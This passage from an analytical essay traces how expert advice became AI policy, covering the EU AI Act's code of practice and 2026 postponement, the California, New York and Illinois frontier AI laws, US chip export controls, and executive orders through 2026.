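That condition matters because the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. The Act's duties bind all of them, but a company that hasn't signed can look for another way to show that it complies. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act, says that such codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption of compliance. It also removed the Commission's power to approve codes by a formal legal act. For the first year, the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models.

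The nine months can't fairly be compared with the 60 months for social scoring, because the experts were explaining a duty that legislators had already enacted, and nobody had to vote on their text. The arrangement is still useful for a fast-moving technology. Legislators decide who must act and leave the technical content to people who can revise it without amending the statute.

### The 2026 postponement

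The rules for high-risk systems depended on a much slower process, the writing of technical standards. Companies were supposed to follow these standards, which turn a phrase like "appropriate level of accuracy" into something an engineer can check. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply. In May 2023, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to deliver the standards by April 2025. According to European Parliament Research, the bodies missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. The first standard came out in October 2026, 41 months after the request, which was longer than Parliament and the Council had taken to pass the whole Act.

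In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk duties in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Parliament gave final approval on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The amendment became law on 8 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun.

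| Duties | Original date | Date now | Months from the Act's signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight banned practices | 2 February 2025 | unchanged | 8 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged | 14 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 42, up from 26 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 50, up from 38 |

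The group published its seven requirements in April 2019. For a hiring tool, the duties that resemble them will now begin 104 months later.

The official reason given in the amendment was that late standards and the late appointment of national authorities had together made compliance more expensive than expected. There was also a political reason. The Council's announcement of its final vote presented the amendment as a step towards a more competitive Europe, and traced it to reports on the EU economy by two former Italian prime ministers, Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi.

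Companies had been pressing for a delay too. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Siemens, Philips and Mistral, asked for a two-year "clock-stop", according to Newswav's *Privacy, consumer groups warn against delays and backtracking on AI Act*. Within a year they got a delay of 16 months for most high-risk systems and 12 months for the rest, while the expert group had waited five years for its ban on scoring. The comparison suggests that advice to postpone regulation becomes policy faster than advice to create it, although changing a date is much easier than writing a law, and the lack of standards was a real problem regardless of who raised it.

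Civil society groups opposed the amendment from the start. *Open letter* (2025), from the digital-rights network EDRi and its allies, argued against any delay four months before the Commission proposed one. Their next letter, *Open Letter Safeguard AI Act* (2026), objected that the Commission had produced no impact assessment and had not consulted the public properly. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* argues that if legislators reopen a law before it applies, companies can treat the waiting period as a second chance to weaken it. This seems the most serious point for anyone deciding when a law should start to apply.

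Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticizes the amendment from the opposite side, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only postponed these demands instead of reducing them. Raposo is right that most of the duties survive, but the delay can exempt some systems from them. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting them, unless it significantly changes the design. Every system launched in the extra 16 months can benefit. How much this matters depends on how often developers redesign their products, which for AI software is usually quite often.

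In the same amendment, the EU also moved quickly to ban AI tools that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Agence Europe connects the ban to a scandal over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026), a press release of 26 March, announced that Parliament wanted such a ban, which took effect about eight months later, on 2 December. The harm was obvious, few people would defend it in public, and a bill was already going through.

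None of that helps with the high-risk duties, because the technical work they depend on is unfinished. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one of the standards, and they have until December 2027, when the first high-risk duties apply, to finish the rest. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 European AI experts in mid-2024, very few of them from industry. They broadly agreed that whether regulation stays useful depends more on implementation and enforcement than on its scope or technical details.

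## California's expert working group and the frontier AI laws of three US states, 2024 to 2026

In February 2024, while the EU was finishing the AI Act, Scott Wiener, a California state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which dealt only with frontier models. In California, a bill's "sponsors" are the outside groups that promote it and often help to write it. SB 1047 had three: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of a non-profit that studies extreme risks from AI; Encode Justice, a youth group; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy. Their advice reached the legislature as a bill, so nobody had to turn a report into legal text first.

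The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill that later replaced it, sets out the earlier bill's requirements. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a safety protocol, protection against theft, and a way to shut the model down. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Independent auditors would have checked compliance, and a new state Board of Frontier Models would have kept the rules up to date. If a model caused deaths or serious damage, the state could have fined its developer up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, and 30% for a repeat offence.

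The legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Above all, he wanted a law informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", meaning evidence about where the technology was heading.

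### Nine months of study

Newsom asked three people to lead a working group to supply this evidence. They were Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI; Jennifer Chayes, dean of computing at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state supreme court who runs the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Li had argued publicly against SB 1047 that summer. The group published a draft on 18 March 2025 and its final report on 17 June, just under nine months after the veto.

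*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) offered eight broad principles and took no side on any bill. It included no draft bill text, whereas the national security commission had sent Congress draft text along with its advice.

The working group reviewed research on AI and compared it with how governments had handled earlier technologies, but ran no experiments and made no forecasts of its own. Tobacco companies had suppressed independent research, and oil companies had not fully shared what they knew about the climate, so the group concluded that outsiders should check AI companies' safety claims, an approach it summed up as "trust but verify". Some of the historical cases were more encouraging. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and the US government required belts in new cars from 1968 without making cars less useful or American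 carmakers less competitive. The group added that society has only a fraction of that time to settle the rules for AI.

On the trajectory of AI, the group relied mostly on the first *International AI Safety Report* and on the safety documents that AI companies publish with their models. The international report described disagreement among its experts about whether progress over the next few years would be slow, rapid or extremely rapid, and the group didn't try to settle the matter. Instead, the group argued that, since nobody could predict the trajectory well, the state should pass laws that force the disclosure of evidence. This wasn't really the analysis Newsom had asked for, though it was probably the more honest answer. The group could have given it in much less than nine months.

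Over 60 people and organisations commented on the March draft. Universities, companies and civil society each supplied at least a quarter of the comments. In response, the group sharpened its criticism of compute thresholds, discussed the constitutional limits on forcing companies to publish information, and put more emphasis on starting with a narrow definition of a reportable incident. It also had to update its account of the risks, because part of the draft had gone out of date in the three months before the final report. In May, Anthropic had added stricter safeguards to its new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

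### From the report to SB 53

Wiener had introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January 2025, before the working group had published anything. At first it contained two modest pieces of SB 1047, whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The Senate passed it 37–0. In July, about three weeks after the final report, Wiener added requirements to publish safety information (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The Assembly's privacy committee then compared the bill with the report point by point and got Wiener to agree to several additions, including independent audits from 2030.

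Most of the cuts came in amendments dated 5 September. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed them in its second analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), on 11 September, and said they were made "to address opposition concerns". The changes came so late that some groups may not have had time to update their positions on the bill. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto and 104 days after the final report.

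| The report's advice | The bill after the July hearing | The law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Make developers publish how they handle risk, security and testing | A detailed safety protocol, and a report on each new model | Both remain with less detail, and the main duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Consider protecting whistleblowers even where nobody has broken a law | Covers employees and contractors | Covers only employees who work on critical safety risks |
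| Require developers to report incidents, and let users report them too | Reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Same deadlines, but fewer incidents count |
| Have independent outsiders assess the risks | Yearly audits from 2030 | No audits; large developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| Don't rely on compute alone, and keep thresholds easy to update | 10^26 operations and $100 million in revenue; the attorney general can change the definition | 10^26 operations, and $500 million for the main duties; a state department can only recommend changes |

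The law follows the working group's advice most closely on transparency. Bommasani and colleagues had named five areas in which developers should disclose more, and the law covers three: safety practices, security and testing before release. It leaves out how developers acquire training data, which a narrower California law already addressed, and what happens once people start using a model. The second omission is odd because the group found companies most secretive in that area. Major developers scored an average of 15% for it on a transparency index the group cited.

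The law protects employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public safety even if the company has broken no law, which the group thought most existing laws failed to do. But it covers only staff whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, so other employees may have to rely on weaker general rules. Contractors lost their protection in September, including the outside testers whom companies hire to find dangerous behaviour. Their exclusion doesn't contradict the report, which had presented the treatment of contractors as a trade-off between better accountability and higher costs.

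The reporting system follows the group's design closely. Developers must report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, members of the public may also report them, and the office will publish anonymized yearly summaries. The group had also advised starting with a narrow definition of an incident, which partly supports the cuts made in September, but those cuts were large. The July version of the bill would have required developers to report any theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The final law requires a report only if the theft results in death or injury, which is too late for the report to serve as a warning.

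Independent assessment was the group's least successful recommendation. The group had called it "essential" because developers working alone can't fully understand their own technology. It also favoured a legal safe harbour for outside researchers, whom companies can currently ban for testing a model without permission. The law includes neither an audit requirement nor a safe harbour.

The treatment of thresholds is harder to judge, because both sides cited the report. The group had warned against using compute alone, and the committee presented the $100 million revenue test as a response. But the group had also warned against thresholds based on a developer's size, since a small company can build a dangerous model. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations quoted that warning against the bill in September. Their objection was fair, although the group had also accepted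 that exempting small firms can make sense when the aim is to protect start-ups, as Wiener's was. The legislature had also just raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million to satisfy the bill's opponents.

### How much of the law came from the report

The link between advice and law is better documented here than for any of the advice to Congress or the European Commission. The July analysis described the bill as an attempt to implement the working group's recommendations. The bill's opening findings named the group and copied several sentences from its report almost word for word, including one warning that "a significant information asymmetry can develop" when companies study their own products. The press release for the signing, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Governor of California, 2025), called the law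 "responsive to" the report.

Findings impose no duties, though, and most of the provisions that do were already in SB 1047, including whistleblower protection, published safety protocols, audits and the 10^26 threshold. None of the law's specific numbers comes from the report, which recommended incident reporting without mentioning 15 days and didn't propose fines for AI developers. The group's main contribution to the text seems to have been the system for reporting incidents, and perhaps the emphasis on disclosure over liability. That emphasis was already spreading, as the Carnegie Endowment found bills in New York and Michigan also moving toward disclosure, partly because SB 1047 had been so controversial.

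New York also gives a rough idea of what might have happened without the report. Its legislature passed a bill with safety protocols and incident reporting on 12 June 2025, five days before the California group finished. Legislators there could have read the March draft, but Bommasani and colleagues mention the New York bill as already under discussion, and the main ideas were publicly available.

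California lacked a governor willing to sign in 2024, and the report may have done more to change that. Newsom's two stated objections to SB 1047 apply almost equally to SB 53, which also covers only models above 10^26 operations and also applies regardless of whether anyone is using a model in a high-risk setting. But SB 53 demands much less of companies. Unlike SB 1047, it doesn't stop a company from releasing a dangerous model or require it to be able to shut one down. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company that has to pay it. Most plausibly, Newsom wanted a lighter bill and a respectable reason for signing it, and the working group gave him the reason. In his statement at the signing, Wiener thanked Newsom for both convening the group and "working with us to refine the legislation".

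If that is right, the group helped the bill survive what Signé's review calls the decision window. A panel convened by the person who holds the veto is well placed to do that, but it can also be a polite way to delay. California had no frontier law during the year between the veto and the signing, and the law it then enacted was much weaker than the vetoed bill. The group's three leaders gave measured praise, saying that SB 53 "moves us towards" the principles in their report.

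The figure of 104 days understates how long the advice took to become law. The March draft already contained the main proposals, and counting from then gives 195 days, or a little over six months. The whistleblower rules and safety protocols, which Wiener first proposed in February 2024, took almost 20 months. The 195 days are still shorter than the nine months Congress needed for the national security commission's best results. Much of the speed came from having a bill already under way, as with the EU's rules on general-purpose models.

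SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, three months after Newsom signed it. The state's technology department must send the legislature its first recommendations on updating the law's definitions by the start of 2027. Some of the group's members have stayed involved. Cuéllar and Scott Singer, one of the report's two lead writers, co-wrote *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), which argues that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad.

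### New York borrows the text

The New York bill was the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, introduced by Assembly member Alex Bores. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, October 2025) noted that the bill resembled SB 53 in many ways. It was also tougher, allowing the state to fine a developer up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and giving developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

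Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, more than six months after the legislature passed it. New York governors can sign a bill on condition that the legislature later passes agreed changes, known as chapter amendments. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, found that Hochul's amendments brought the act closer to California's law, although some differences remained. The act kept its 72-hour deadline, but the maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million. The duties begin on 1 January 2027.

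Hochul signed New York's law 81 days after Newsom signed California's. Borrowing from California's law probably shortened the negotiation, because both sides could settle on wording that another governor had accepted and that the companies were already preparing to follow. It can't have saved much time on the original draft, which New York's legislators had finished months before Newsom signed. The borrowing also moved New York's requirements, which had originally been more demanding, closer to California's.

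### Illinois adds audits

Illinois followed with Senate Bill 315. The state Senate passed it 52–5, and the House passed it 110–0 on 27 May 2026, according to NBC News figures repeated by the blog anintent. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, about nine months after California's law. Joseph Dunne, writing for George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, treats the three laws as a coordinated template with common definitions and scope. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) finds that all three share a core of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

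| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 6 July 2026 |
| Months since the previous state signed | – | 3 | 7 |
| Duties begin | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Audits in 2028 |
| Yearly independent audits | No | No | Yes |

With shared text, Illinois legislators didn't have to define frontier developers and catastrophic risk from scratch, and could concentrate on the new part, an audit requirement. Starting in 2028, large developers will have to pay an independent auditor to check their safety practices every year. The idea had already come up in California, where SB 1047 included audits in 2024, the expert working group recommended outside assessment in 2025, and Wiener agreed to audits that July but gave them up in September. Less than nine months after opponents got audits removed in California, no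 member of the Illinois House voted against them.

The California report probably doesn't deserve credit for this, because Bommasani and colleagues mention an Illinois bill with yearly audits that was already being considered when they wrote. If the report did help, its recommendation took about 16 months from the March draft to enactment, and will take at least 33 months to have any effect.

The practical objection to audits is that hardly anyone is qualified to do them. The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* points out that AI auditors have no licences, certification or widely accepted standards, and predicts that their audits will be inconsistent or even meaningless. When New York was considering audits, CCIA, a trade association for computer and internet companies, noted that the EU's code of practice lets developers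 use internal assessments in some cases. It argued that a state requiring outside auditors would therefore be stricter than Europe without improving safety.

The California committee had already answered much of this in July 2025. It accepted that the auditing industry was immature, but argued that a legal duty with a distant start date would give firms a reason to enter the industry. It compared developers that assess themselves to students who grade their own exams. The committee has the better argument on the principle, but the critics deserve more weight on the timing, because California's abandoned plan allowed more than four years for the industry to grow, while Illinois has allowed about 18 months. The EU also set a start date for its high-risk duties before anyone had written the standards they depended on, and had to postpone the duties.

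### Objections to making AI law state by state

Only three states have passed frontier AI laws, and they copied from one another, so the usual complaint that state laws will subject companies to fifty different sets of rules applies less to frontier models. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls such a patchwork "costly, confusing, and self-defeating" and wants Congress to replace it with a single federal law. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) replied to similar complaints that states enacted only 21% of active AI bills in 2025. This is a weaker reply, because 21% still amounted to 219 new laws in one year.

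Frazier and Thierer, in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, object that a few large Democratic states are imposing their views on everyone else. Dunne does not share their complaint, but he expects a similar effect. He thinks many developers will follow the strictest common standard everywhere, as global companies did with the EU's privacy law, which would make the three state laws close to a national one. As states copy one another's laws, the objection that the laws form a patchwork weakens, but the objection that a few states are setting national policy grows stronger.

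Supporters answer that the federal government had left frontier AI unregulated. Anthropic told the California legislature that it would prefer federal rules, but that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". SB 53 also allows the Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with a federal standard that is at least as strict. The state laws may even have made a federal law easier to write. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, a discussion draft that two members of Congress published in June 2026 would apply much of the three states' approach nationally, though it would also override other state laws on the subject.

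Another worry is that the companies may have shaped the laws themselves. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the strictest state bills failed while modest ones that mirrored what companies were already doing became law. Anthropic wrote in its letter supporting SB 53 that the bill would formalise practices that it and other leading developers already followed. The committee also noted that Anthropic had mentioned the $100 million revenue threshold in its own proposal, published on 7 July 2025. The committee's amendments included the threshold nine days later, a faster uptake than any of the working group's recommendations had.

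Anthropic argues in its defence that voluntary practices are fragile. As models become more powerful, competition may tempt developers to publish and test less, and a law removes the advantage of doing so. The argument is fair, and also convenient for a company that already pays for these practices. It is weakened by the fact that SB 53 lets each developer write its own safety framework. The law punishes companies for breaking their promises but sets no minimum for what they must promise, so a cautious company can end up with stricter legal duties than a careless one. Even the audits in Illinois will only partly help if auditors measure each company against a standard it chose.

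## US chip export controls and executive orders, 2020 to 2026

The state laws all needed a majority of legislators, but a president can regulate parts of the AI industry without one because Congress has already delegated broad powers over exports and defence production. Advisers who seek executive action need to persuade only a few officials, and in the early 2020s several became officials themselves.

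### A plan to keep China buying chips

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. In 2020 and 2021, its research fellow Saif Khan wrote a series of papers on the supply of advanced computer chips, which AI developers need in large numbers. The aim of the whole series is clear from the title of an early paper, *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, which Khan wrote with Carrick Flynn and the Brookings Institution published in April 2020 (dated from the references in CSET's *Preserving the Chokepoints*). That October, *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* (Khan 2020) reviewed the export rules already in force. In January 2021, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan 2021) set out detailed proposals for a range of possible controls.

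China was spending about $15 billion a year on subsidies for its chip industry, but its factories couldn't make advanced chips without foreign tools. The most important were lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon, and only the Netherlands and Japan made the kinds needed to mass-produce advanced chips. Khan argued that if those two countries and the United States refused to sell their tools, China would have to keep buying advanced chips from abroad, and the sellers could then decide who in China got them.

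Khan recommended "presumptive denial" for the tools, meaning that officials would normally refuse a licence. Officials had been deciding case by case and usually approving. For the chips, Khan wanted to block military and repressive uses but allow ordinary commercial sales, since a country still buying chips has something to lose. Khan also warned against the United States acting alone, because Chinese customers would switch to suppliers in other countries and the American industry would decline.

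The National Security Commission on AI gave similar advice about tools in its March 2021 final report, calling for coordination with the Netherlands and Japan. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, was one of the commissioners, so the two recommendations weren't fully independent.

### What the Commerce Department issued

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. *The United States Announces Export Controls* describes the measure as an interim final rule, which an agency can put into effect before considering public comments. CSIS noted that most of the legal tools were old, but the department had never combined them in this way. One of these tools was the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods that foreign companies make with American technology.

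| | Khan's proposal, January 2021 | The rule, October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking tools | Deny them to advanced Chinese factories | Denies them |
| Advanced chips | Keep selling to civilian buyers | Restricts the best AI chips for all of China |
| Cut-off for factories | 28 or 16 nanometres (smaller means newer) | 16 or 14 nanometres for processors |
| Allies | Act together | The US acted alone; Japan and the Netherlands followed in 2023 |
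| Expertise | Control technical data, which would also limit repairs | Bars US citizens and green card holders from supporting advanced chip production |

Khan's paper had helped with the choice of cut-off by estimating what each option would cost toolmakers. With a 28-nanometre cut-off, they would lose a Chinese market projected to be worth $7.5 billion in 2021, compared with $1.1 billion at 16 nanometres.

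The rule followed Khan's advice on tools but went against it on chips. Khan wanted to keep Chinese companies as customers and use their dependence as leverage, whereas the rule immediately cut them off from the best AI chips. Officials may have doubted that they could tell civilian buyers from military ones. The tool controls came 21 months after Khan's January 2021 paper, or about 29 months after Khan's earlier paper with Flynn, if that paper was specific enough to count. The nationwide chip restriction can't be timed from the January paper because that paper recommended something milder.

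Officials seem to have spent only about six of those months preparing the rule. A magazine feature, *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future*, describes a breakfast where Matheny and Tarun Chhabra, both then working on technology at the White House, told the Commerce Department's Alan Estevez that they were planning something big and would need help. In *How Oct 7 Went Down, AI Avatars, Farewell My Concubine*, ChinaTalk guessed from the speed and secrecy that a small White House team had worked late nights on the rule.

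The rule took effect in stages over two weeks. *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus* (Ambrose, 2022) reported that chip firms had to suspend some of their work in China immediately. None of the statutes in the previous sections took effect nearly as quickly.

But the rule left a gap, and chip designers such as Nvidia kept selling Chinese customers slightly slower chips, which the Commerce Department itself judged to have "nearly comparable AI model training capability" (CSIS, 2025). The department extended the controls to a much larger set of chips a year later, in October 2023. That was slow relative to the pace of AI development, though legislatures rarely amend a law so soon.

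### From the think tank to the White House

Matheny held several senior White House posts between March 2021 and June 2022. During that time Matheny hired Benjamin Buchanan, who had directed CSET's project on cybersecurity and AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Semafor called Buchanan "one of the key architects" of the chip restrictions. Khan joined the National Security Council to work on semiconductors and AI, and later became the Commerce Secretary's principal adviser on AI policy, according to IFP's profile page *Saif Khan*.

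This links the advice to the rule more strongly than similar wording could. It also makes CSET's own contribution harder to isolate, because Khan and Matheny might have pushed for much the same controls even if CSET had published nothing. The papers probably mattered most for their technical groundwork. CSET had already worked out which tools China couldn't replace, which countries made them and where to set the limits, and a small team with six months to write a rule would have struggled to do all that from scratch.

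### RAND and the 2023 executive order

After leaving the White House, Matheny became head of RAND, a non-profit research organisation that runs four research centres for the US government. On 22 June 2023, he told a House committee that companies should have to report large AI training runs, and suggested 10^26 operations as a possible threshold (Matheny, 2023, *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*).

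President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October, 130 days later, and it used the same number. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations (Federal Register, 2023). The reports had to cover the developers' training plans, their protection against theft and the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. The order required these reports under the Defense Production Act of 1950.

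The order also required owners of large computing clusters to report them. Matheny had suggested a threshold of more than 1,000 AI chips, but the order set it at 10^20 operations per second, which required at least tens of thousands of the best chips then on sale. A cluster of that size running at full capacity would reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

In September 2023, RAND scientist Jeff Alstott gave a Senate subcommittee six more detailed proposals in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023). He had previously worked on technology at the White House.

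| Alstott's proposals, September 2023 | The order, October 2023 |
|---|---|
| Large clusters: report them, secure them and check who uses them for big training runs | Owners report them; cloud companies would check foreign customers |
| Models above 10^26 operations: require protection against theft | Developers report what protection they have |
| The same models: independent safety assessments, with unsafe models held back | Developers report the results of their own tests |
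| A safe harbour for sharing safety problems | An advisory board, but no safe harbour |
| Gene synthesis (two proposals): check customers and screen for dangerous sequences | Both, through conditions on federal research funding |

Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny in September 2024 that the order "captures all six" of these recommendations. The order covered most of the subjects Alstott raised, but it usually imposed only a duty to report where Alstott wanted a duty to be safe, and it gave nobody the power to stop a release.

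RAND and its critics agree that RAND contributed to the order and disagree mainly about how much. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Cruz cites a Politico report that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for the section on safety and reporting. According to the letter, Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help days before Biden signed the order, and a spokesperson later described that help as initial recommendations for some provisions. The letter is openly partisan, and in it Cruz accuses the administration of planning to use AI rules for censorship.

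If RAND was helping with the text, the 130 days don't measure how long it took to persuade the White House. Officials may have heard the proposal privately before Matheny published it, or may already have been considering it.

### The complaint about funders

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, funded much of this work. Its money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to the Washington Examiner, the foundation gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of the think tank's funding. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) records a $10.5 million gift to RAND, for Matheny to spend at his discretion, in the month Biden signed the order. Cruz put the year's total at $16 million. The foundation also supported the Horizon Institute, which places AI staff in federal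 agencies and think tanks.

Critics see a conflict of interest because Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. When Biden signed the order, Matheny was also one of the five trustees who helped oversee the company. Cruz argued that the order would protect large, established AI companies like Anthropic from competition.

RAND's standard reply, given in a footnote to both testimonies, is that it screens projects for conflicts of interest, discloses who pays for its published research and has policies to protect its intellectual independence. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2024) explains that the foundation had been impressed by Matheny's earlier work in government and at CSET. That is a good reason to fund someone, but it doesn't address the complaint that one donor had become too important.

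Buchanan told the Examiner that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". Georgetown kept paying his salary while he worked for the government, under a law that lets agencies borrow academics, but the government reimbursed the university every month. Buchanan added that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Examiner concedes that donors often pick people who already agree with them.

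The claim that the order shielded big companies from competition is not very convincing, because its main reporting duties fell on those companies, and a start-up training a model well below the threshold had nothing to report. The chip controls fit the claim better, since they hold back Chinese rivals of American AI developers, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep them. But the controls also cost Nvidia sales, so they did not benefit the whole industry.

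More worryingly, an official might hear the same recommendation from CSET, RAND and a Horizon fellow who works nearby, and take it for a consensus. One foundation chose to fund all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, though they could all be right.

### How quickly a new president can undo it

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Repealing a statute would have required votes in both houses of Congress.

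A week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended chip controls to most of the world. It would have exempted only 18 close allies from its complicated licensing rules, according to ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025). Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but the Commerce Department announced on 13 May that it was withdrawing the rule, so the main requirements never took effect.

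The new administration promised a replacement, but the law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* found its form and timing unclear. In December 2025 ITIF still complained that the government had no clear and consistent policy on chip exports. For example, the administration blocked sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, in April 2025 and agreed to allow them again in July.

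The threshold of 10^26 operations in Biden's order outlasted the order itself. Scott Wiener used the same threshold in the bill he introduced in California in February 2024, and very likely took it from the order. It also appears in SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed eight months after Trump revoked the order. If Wiener did take the number from the order, Matheny's suggestion took four months to become a federal order and 27 months to become a state law, which a president can't revoke by executive order.

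### Washington takes control again in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the administration reconsidered its opposition to oversight. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug". An article in Just Security traces the idea to Mike Posner of New York University, among others. Its writer works for Posner and so has a reason to give him credit, but acknowledges that the administration did not make vetting mandatory.

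The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, found that the federal AI testing centre was underfunded compared with similar institutes abroad (cited in Fortune, 2026). Congress had approved up to $10 million to expand the centre in January 2026.

Trump was due to sign an AI executive order in May but pulled the draft hours before the ceremony. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reported that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had played key roles in lobbying against it. Trump signed a version on 2 June. It asks developers to let the government examine the most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and directs agencies to develop a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models are covered. Participation is voluntary, and the order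 states that it does not authorise a licensing requirement.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and its public version, Fable. The Brennan Center (2026) described the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable. Anthropic took both models off the market until 1 July.

It is hard to find any advisory work behind this decision. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of a licensing regime, "an arbitrary, post-hoc system". An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog considered the export rules a strained legal basis for the decision. The government could instead have put the models themselves on the list of controlled goods, but the category for them was supposed to come from the AI Diffusion Rule, which the same administration had withdrawn a year earlier.

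OpenAI then limited the 26 June launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said these events had proved its earlier prediction that the voluntary order would work as a preapproval system. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the other side of politics, reached the same conclusion. The government now decides what standards a model must meet, who sees it early and when the public gets it, roughly as a licensing authority would.

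Officials reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the campaign group Protect Democracy is suing to see it. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), in the legal publication Lawfare, still listed basic uncertainties, such as which models the framework covers and whether companies may share those models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two articles are not independent sources. "De facto licensing" is a fair description of June and July, but it rests on the treatment of two companies.

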